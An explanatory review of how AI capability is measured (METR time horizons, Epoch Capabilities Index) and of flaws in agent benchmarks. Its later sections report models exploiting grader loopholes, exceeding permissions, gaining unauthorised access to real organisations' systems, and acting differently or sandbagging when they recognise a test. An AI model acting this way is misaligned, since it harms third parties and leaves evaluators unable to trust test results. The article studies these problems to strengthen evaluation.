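| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some of them by 20%. With the corrected method, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

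METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Recent growth looks faster, but the estimated rate depends on the tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old task suite and 131 days on the new one. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

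METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

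### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, but every suite has a longest task. Version 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In January, METR noted that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. The scale had in effect saturated by May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

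When a model's horizon is near the length of the suite's longest tasks, the estimate depends on how the fitted curve continues where there is little data. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the few failures on easy tasks makes the logistic curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rose from a little over an hour to more than two.

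METR also fitted several other plausible curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A version that gave every model the same slope best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop comes from five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's explanation is that a handful of tasks can change the estimate substantially. The published error bars, which often extend a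 factor of two in each direction, allow for this.

Strong models create a further problem when they break a task's rules to pass it. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how such runs were treated. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks aimed at difficult, lengthy work. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Five tasks can reveal an important new ability, but they are too few to estimate a horizon precisely.

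The November suite extends the range, but Faisal reports that its human times are mostly estimates. METR had earlier compared such estimates with measured times, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. If METR overestimated the human times for all the longest tasks by a factor of four, a horizon of 40 hours would actually be 10 hours. At the current rate of growth, that difference is about seven months of progress.

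### Whose working time counts

The human times also depend on who does the tasks. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the project, so someone who works on it every day would probably be faster. METR acknowledges this and describes a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

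Different people also take very different amounts of time on the same task. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of the true time. This variation can bias the horizon as well as make it less precise, because the tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose times were overestimated. One correction METR tried lowered the leading models' horizons by roughly 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

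Other corrections raise the horizons. METR's average counts only successful attempts, so it leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

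The same analysis found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, as one would expect if the errors affect all tasks alike. If every human time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend would change if the errors differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, their speed would make the long tasks look too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

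### Clean tasks and messy work

METR and its critics agree that the tasks are much tidier than most paid work. Each task comes with clear instructions, needs no conversation with colleagues, and has a result that a program can score. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that scores were substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

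Maintainers in METR's study of SWE-bench Verified would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. If half of passing work were unacceptable at every task length, the model with the one-hour horizon in the worked example would meet this stricter standard on 40% of 18-minute tasks. Under automatic scoring, it succeeds on 40% of 85-minute tasks.

METR replies that the trend may still hold in other fields. When it estimated horizons there, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An employer in another field therefore can't directly apply a figure such as "one working week", which describes METR's tasks.

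### Whether each doubling is an equal step

METR's chart shows every tenfold increase in task length as the same distance, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. To test whether this is fair, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI models and compared this with how long it takes humans, without assuming a straight-line relationship.

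The relationship between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is for models was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks with little real improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours required much more.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the simpler curve on all 12 of their measures. For some older models, the new horizons were outside METR's 95% intervals, but the overall picture changed little. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time, the points almost matched METR's original chart. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on these tasks than of task length.

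This distinction matters more as tasks get longer. Nobody knows whether the relationship between time and difficulty stays straight above 30 hours. For an AI agent, a week-long task might be barely harder than a two-day one, or it might need abilities that no shorter task tests. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing this relationship alongside the horizons, so readers can see where a longer horizon reflects a real gain.

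### How overlapping results link benchmarks

Timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive. Ho and colleagues avoid it by using results that already exist. Their method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then applies the logistic curve to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark whose items are about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small increase in ability takes a model from solving few of them to solving most.

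No model has to be run on every benchmark. Suppose an older model was run only on an easy benchmark, a newer one only on a hard benchmark, and a third on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | – |
| Linking | 88% | 27% |
| Newer | – | 73% |

Let both slopes be 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty be 0. A score of s then corresponds to a gap of ln(s/(1 − s)) between ability and difficulty:

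1. The older model's 50% gives a gap of 0, so its ability is 0.
2. The linking model's 88% on the easy benchmark gives a gap of about 2, so its ability is 2.
3. Its 27% on the hard benchmark gives a gap of about −1, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3.
4. The newer model's 73% gives a gap of about 1, so its ability is 4.

The method also estimates the missing scores, about 98% for the newer model on the easy benchmark and about 5% for the older model on the hard one.

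All the estimates in this example depend on the linking model. Suppose that model had seen some of the easy benchmark's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73% there. Its true ability would be 1, the hard benchmark's difficulty 2, and the newer model's ability 3. The leak would have raised the newer model's rating by one unit, even though that model was never tested on the easy benchmark.

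These estimates also depend on the hard benchmark's slope. If it were 2 instead of 1, the benchmark's difficulty would be 2.5 and the newer model's ability would be 3. Scores from a single linking model aren't enough to determine the slope, but adding a second linking model with a different ability could be.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. They then fitted each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope to all the scores at once. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, and the leading models gained about 0.55 a year.

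### Current scores and what lies behind them

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* now uses a scale with larger numbers. In November 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had also changed its statistical method so that it could estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

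These probabilities rest on the assumption that "more capable" has a single meaning. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate scores for the two subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but its 164 in software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A software company that chose by overall score would have picked the model with the weaker coding results.

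Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and chose this version for its simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the method accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. Claude models did better than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. This is consistent with companies concentrating on different skills, though it is weak evidence of what they intended.

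The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. The 2025 version included FrontierMath, on which even a perfect model might have scored only 58% before Epoch AI corrected it. With a slope of 1, that score implies an ability only 0.3 above the benchmark's difficulty, however good the model is. Other benchmarks can offset an error like this, but not if several have the same fault, such as favouring tasks that are easy to grade.

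New benchmarks also distort the scale. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores are too low to tell whether a test is hard or extremely hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Separating the best models depends on these hardest tests, so the top of the scale is the least certain part, as it is with time horizons.

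Lastly, the index has no natural unit. If Epoch AI halved every ability and difficulty and doubled every slope, the equation would predict the same scores. Fixing the zero and the size of a point removes this ambiguity, but doesn't show that a point near 170 represents the same difference in ability as a point near 130. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does.

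That objection applies to claims about acceleration. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for models that reason before answering. If points near the top are easier to gain, a model could beat the trend without unusual progress. The evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 is better than its predecessors is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on the scale having equal units.

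### A weighted average instead

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes a simpler index, a weighted average of a model's benchmark scores. With equal weights, the linking model in the example would get (88 + 27)/2 = 57.5%. The other two models would have no average until someone ran them on the missing benchmark.

A weighted average is easier to check than the Epoch Capabilities Index because readers can see which benchmark caused a rise. Testing another model can also change a model's score on Epoch AI's index, since every new result affects the estimates of benchmark difficulty, but it doesn't change a weighted average. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra's overall score as 166, three points below the later figure, although the change of method moved scores by only about one point on average.

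The average has a top mark, however. As its benchmarks saturate, the firm has to replace them with harder ones, and the new averages can't be compared directly with the old ones. An average also weights every percentage point equally. On a logistic curve, going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as large an increase in ability as going from 50% to 51%. But near the ceiling, a single error in the answer key can hide that gain, so it isn't obvious that an index should give it more weight.

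In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved its index mostly to private datasets, so outsiders can no longer inspect most of what it measures. The weights remain a matter of judgement. Doubling the weight of coding, for example, changes what counts as a better model, and statistical fitting cannot determine whether that change is right.

### What the scales would have to predict

A time horizon is of little use as a measure of what a model can do unless the time humans need for a task predicts how the model will do on new tasks. It does for software tasks like METR's, and both METR and Nguyen and Fithian tested this on groups of tasks they had left out when fitting their curves. Beyond software, the evidence is weaker. Nguyen and Fithian cite an attempt by METR to apply the method to questions about videos and a 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In both, human time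 had little relation to AI success.

Predictions about real work have been less accurate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the companies' horizons were about 16 and 9 minutes, so the extrapolated ones were roughly nine and six hours.

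The comparison is an imperfect test of METR's measurements because Naam's extrapolated figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate horizons, which combines the errors of both scales. The companies' tasks are also messier than METR's, and staff may hand over the ones they expect to be difficult. Still, Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October, which is evidence against applying even METR's doubling time to this work. If real work merely required a stricter standard, the ratio might stay constant and the trend would still hold.

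For its new open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and the staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. They have made some progress on designing evaluations. METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. But METR has only a few open-ended tasks, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving at them.

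For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the main outside check is whether it predicts time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and used the rest for validation:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. For GPT-5, the formula gives a horizon of about three hours, between METR's older estimate of 2.3 hours and its newer one of 3.6.

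The formula also predicted the horizons of later models well. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues measured, the leading models would have reached an ability of about 3.3 by October 2026, which corresponds to a 33-hour horizon. METR's new figure is close, at about a working week. The match could be partly luck, because an error of 0.1 in the ability changes the horizon by about 45%, and METR has changed its tasks since then.

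The two scales would also correlate fairly well even if they measured different abilities, because both rise with almost every new generation of models. A harder test is to compare models released at about the same time, so that release date can't explain the correlation. In the only such comparison with real work, Hong found a 17-point difference between two models that the index rated about equal.

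Comparisons of this kind would suit all three measures. Evaluators could take the models released in a single quarter and record the order and gaps each scale predicts before people grade the models on new work. METR's time horizons should predict how success falls as the work gets longer, while the two indices should predict which models do best across a mixture of tasks. If the predicted order held but the gaps did not, the scales would still help a buyer choose a model but would be poor evidence for forecasts that extend their trend lines.

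## Agent tests that reward shortcuts or are recognised as tests

An agent that can read files, change settings and run programs may satisfy the grader without completing the task, as in the rule-breaking runs that complicated METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and act differently than it would in real use. Both problems tend to grow with ability, since stronger models are better at finding loopholes and recognising tests.

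Loopholes can distort rankings as well as scores because they help only the models that exploit them, whereas a wrong answer key usually takes a point from every model. Suppose two agents can each solve the same 60 of 100 tasks, and 20 of the other 40 have a loophole. If the first agent exploits none of the loopholes and the second exploits 15, they score 60% and 75%, although they are equally good at the work.

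### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that passing an agent benchmark is evidence of an ability only if two conditions hold. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Each condition can fail in either direction. For example, a loophole can let an agent pass without the ability, and a broken website can make a capable agent fail.

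The team collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI developers use or that had won conference awards. From the known problems with these tests and their own experience of building benchmarks, they drew up a checklist with 43 items:

- Ten items concern the task. Makers should clear away whatever the previous task left behind, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and ideally supply a program that solves the task, to prove that it is possible.
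- Twenty concern the outcome and depend on the type of grader. A grader that searches a reply for a phrase should notice a "not" in front of it, and a model used as a grader needs evidence that it agrees with people.
- Thirteen concern reporting, such as whether the makers estimate the effect of flaws they could not fix.

Zhu and colleagues then applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table gives the size of the main errors they measured, along with those in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test they revised with the checklist.

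| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could reach the material that graded them | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| τ-bench, airline part (customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| CVE-Bench (web security), before revision | The grader accepted signs of an attack that had not worked | Scores about 33 points too high |
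| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests varied too little | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked model grader | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks (using a computer) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | Scores 28 points too low |

In τ-bench, some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks that the booking records haven't changed, so an agent that never replies also passes these tasks. Such an agent scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Requiring repeated success would not expose this fault, because an agent that does nothing gets the same result every time. Its pass^8, the share of tasks passed in all eight attempts, is also 38%.

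Several of these figures are worst cases. An agent with no ability would score the 38%, but a competent agent that refuses impossible requests deserves credit for those tasks. The OSWorld fault lowers scores instead. Thirteen of the 46 browser tasks (28%) had stopped working, so an agent loses the full 28 points only if it would have solved all thirteen. Zhu and colleagues also chose popular benchmarks with public code, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. Their results do show that these faults had gone unexposed even in well-known, heavily used benchmarks.

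Benchmark makers have begun to use the checklist while building their tests. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a test of whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results in science, began with pilot runs that exposed shortcuts. Its makers then hid the final test data from the agent being tested and had a separate agent calculate every score. Another agent, whose judgements they had compared with those of humans, inspects each run for attempts to game the evaluation. They report still lacking a baseline from human researchers.

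### A winning card in a board game

A model can also score in a way that breaks no rule but defeats the purpose of the test. Epoch AI launched a board-game benchmark in July 2026 to test whether AI systems learn from experience. Its launch report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), found little sign that they did. A model plays Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure game about exploring a wilderness, ten times in a row and takes notes as it goes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two games.

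Scores then jumped with GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* links the jump to one card that lets a player avoid much of the planning the game normally requires. Earlier models had played the card without getting its full benefit. The play was legal, and the best of Epoch AI's human testers had also used the card.

On 22 September, Epoch AI banned the card and removed it from the reference materials. It reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 without the card and replaced their scores. GPT-6 Astra's published score also comes from a run without it. Epoch AI kept the older models' scores because the ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other strong models it checked.

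Banning the card makes sense if the aim is to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of what Epoch AI calls "one weird trick". But discovering the trick was arguably learning too, since no earlier model had managed it. Epoch AI still plans to run new models with the card allowed, though it leaves those results off its charts. Showing both scores would let readers decide which one they care about. The human testers played in July and August, when the card was still available, so the human scores on the chart may now be slightly too high for a fair comparison.

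An outside auditor, Generality Labs, had reviewed the benchmark in July and criticised how models had to store what they learned, but it found no particular flaw in the game tasks. The card became a problem only when a stronger model played, so a clean audit of an agent benchmark may not stay valid for long. The revised test can still detect improvement. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to get substantially better over ten games.

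### How well models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. To measure it, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, assembled 746 transcripts, which are records of conversations or of agents at work. Of these, 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use. The procedure has three steps:

1. Show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from an evaluation. Each model gets up to five differently worded questions, which the team picked from a list of 20 because they worked best for that model on a fifth of the transcripts.
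2. Score the transcript by the share of answers that say "evaluation".
3. Calculate the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random one from real use.

The last figure, called *AUROC*, is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly. Across twelve models it ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies, the newest model scored highest. Among Anthropic's models the newest was also the largest, so the trend may partly reflect size. The study doesn't include the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better.

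In a side experiment, six models also mistook coding sessions from real use for evaluations about half the time. Whichever model was judging, sessions with Claude Opus models looked least like tests, with an average score of 0.41, against 0.53 for OpenAI's models and 0.60 for Google's. Comparing a test made up of Gemini transcripts with real use of Claude would therefore make the test look less realistic than it is.

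Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably overstates how often it would notice unprompted, and Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning gives a lower bound. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs on tests for scheming. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

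A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models, and every classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Such a distinction inside a model need not affect what it does, but Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the activity linked to awareness changed how safely the model behaved.

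### Why conduct is harder to test than skill

A model that recognises a mathematics exam may look for the answers or deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but recognising the exam doesn't give it the ability to solve the problems. Good conduct is much easier to fake, because almost any current model can tell that it shouldn't deceive its users or attack a stranger's computer. Evaluators want to learn whether it will also avoid doing these things when it treats the situation as real.

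Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the tests it takes. It misbehaves at a rate *t* when it thinks it is in a test and at a rate *d* when it thinks the situation is real. The evaluator then measures

r × t + (1 − r) × d

If a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. An earlier model that behaved the same way but recognised only half of the tests would have a measured rate of 5%, so the newer model would appear to misbehave a fifth as often.

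OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Better training could explain such a large drop, but so could better recognition of the test. The announcement also doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 100, a true rate of up to about 3% would be consistent with observing no violations.

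The UK government's AI Security Institute faced the same question after a cybersecurity test in which it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%) and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to the models' training or their awareness of the test.

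Models that think they are being tested can also behave worse than they would in real use, because they may believe that nothing they do in a simulation matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Gaining access was less alarming if a model believed those instructions than if it realised the systems were real and continued, though the harm to the organisations was the same.

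In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game tests of their behaviour.

### Reading transcripts and checking the final state

Reading transcripts is the most direct way to find shortcuts and misconduct, and it revealed the loopholes in CORE-Bench, but the number of transcripts can make this difficult. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of its four incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Staff found that incident in August while gathering material for METR.

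Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and again found the four known incidents, but no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the search misses little. A search that misses one incident in five would still find all four 41% of the time. The four also came from tests by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually alike. A stronger check would be to plant many varied examples of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

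Graders can also avoid some shortcuts by inspecting what the agent changed rather than what it reports. For an agent that manages bookings, the grader compares the final database with the one a correct solution would produce. Zhu and colleagues set three conditions for this. The grader has to accept every final state a correct solution could reach, it has to check things that should not have changed, such as other customers' bookings, and the required change has to be too complicated for an agent to produce by accident. The impossible requests in τ-bench fail the last condition because they require no change to the database.

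Before CVE-Bench was revised, its grader checked for one type of attack by looking in a log for signs of an attempt, which alone inflated scores by 32.5 points. Even a perfect check of the final state can't show whether the agent used forbidden means to reach it, so graders also need the transcript to judge the agent's conduct.

### Making tests resemble real use

If models behave differently when they recognise a test, evaluators can try to make the test unrecognisable. One method, from researchers at OpenAI, takes a real conversation, removes the model's last reply and has the model under test write a new one, so the user's messages are genuine. Li and colleagues checked whether this also removes the style of the model from the original conversation. After they regenerated up to nine messages, the original model's identity still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in the scores, about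 as much as before. They recommend using conversations with earlier models from the same family.

That experiment doesn't show whether tests built from real conversations reveal more misconduct than invented tests, which is the evidence most needed to support the method. Real conversations also seldom give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. To learn how a model would act with access to a power grid, an evaluator has to invent the situation, and a more dramatic situation may look more like a test.

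Li and colleagues suggest publishing how often models recognise each benchmark as a test beside its results, so that readers know how far to trust them. Three leading models identified a selection of current benchmarks as evaluations more than 83% of the time on average. This rate depends on the question asked. GPT-5.4 answered "evaluation" at most 5% of the time when asked about the likely motive behind transcripts from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench, but more than 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from.

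The tasks apparently looked like useful work that someone had put in a benchmark. Nobody has established whether looking like useful work or looking like a benchmark would change a model's behaviour, so a single realism score could mislead. A model might also answer dishonestly, which Li and colleagues say neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. If a developer kept editing a test until the model stopped calling it one, the test might have become more realistic, or the model might only have stopped revealing its suspicions.

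### What a safety claim asks of its tests

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) relies on evaluations of both skill and conduct. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment, meaning harmful goals or tendencies, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of what Anthropic's own tests of conduct found. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that it rates the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

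In October, three METR staff members reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

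That doubt about detection makes a clean result much weaker evidence that a model is sound. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw in its conduct, and sound models always pass the tests. If the tests catch 95% of flawed models, a model that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being flawed. If they catch only half, the chance is about 5%, compared with 10% before testing. Developers can estimate the detection rate by deliberately training flawed models and measuring how often evaluators identify them without being told which models are flawed. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those models resemble one that became flawed by accident.

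Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more non-public data for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

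A safety case based on a model's limited capabilities holds only while those limits remain, and it needs tests that can still measure them. According to the commentator, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated. Sandbagging is also most worrying for this kind of safety case, because a model that deliberately failed a test of dangerous skills would make the case look stronger.
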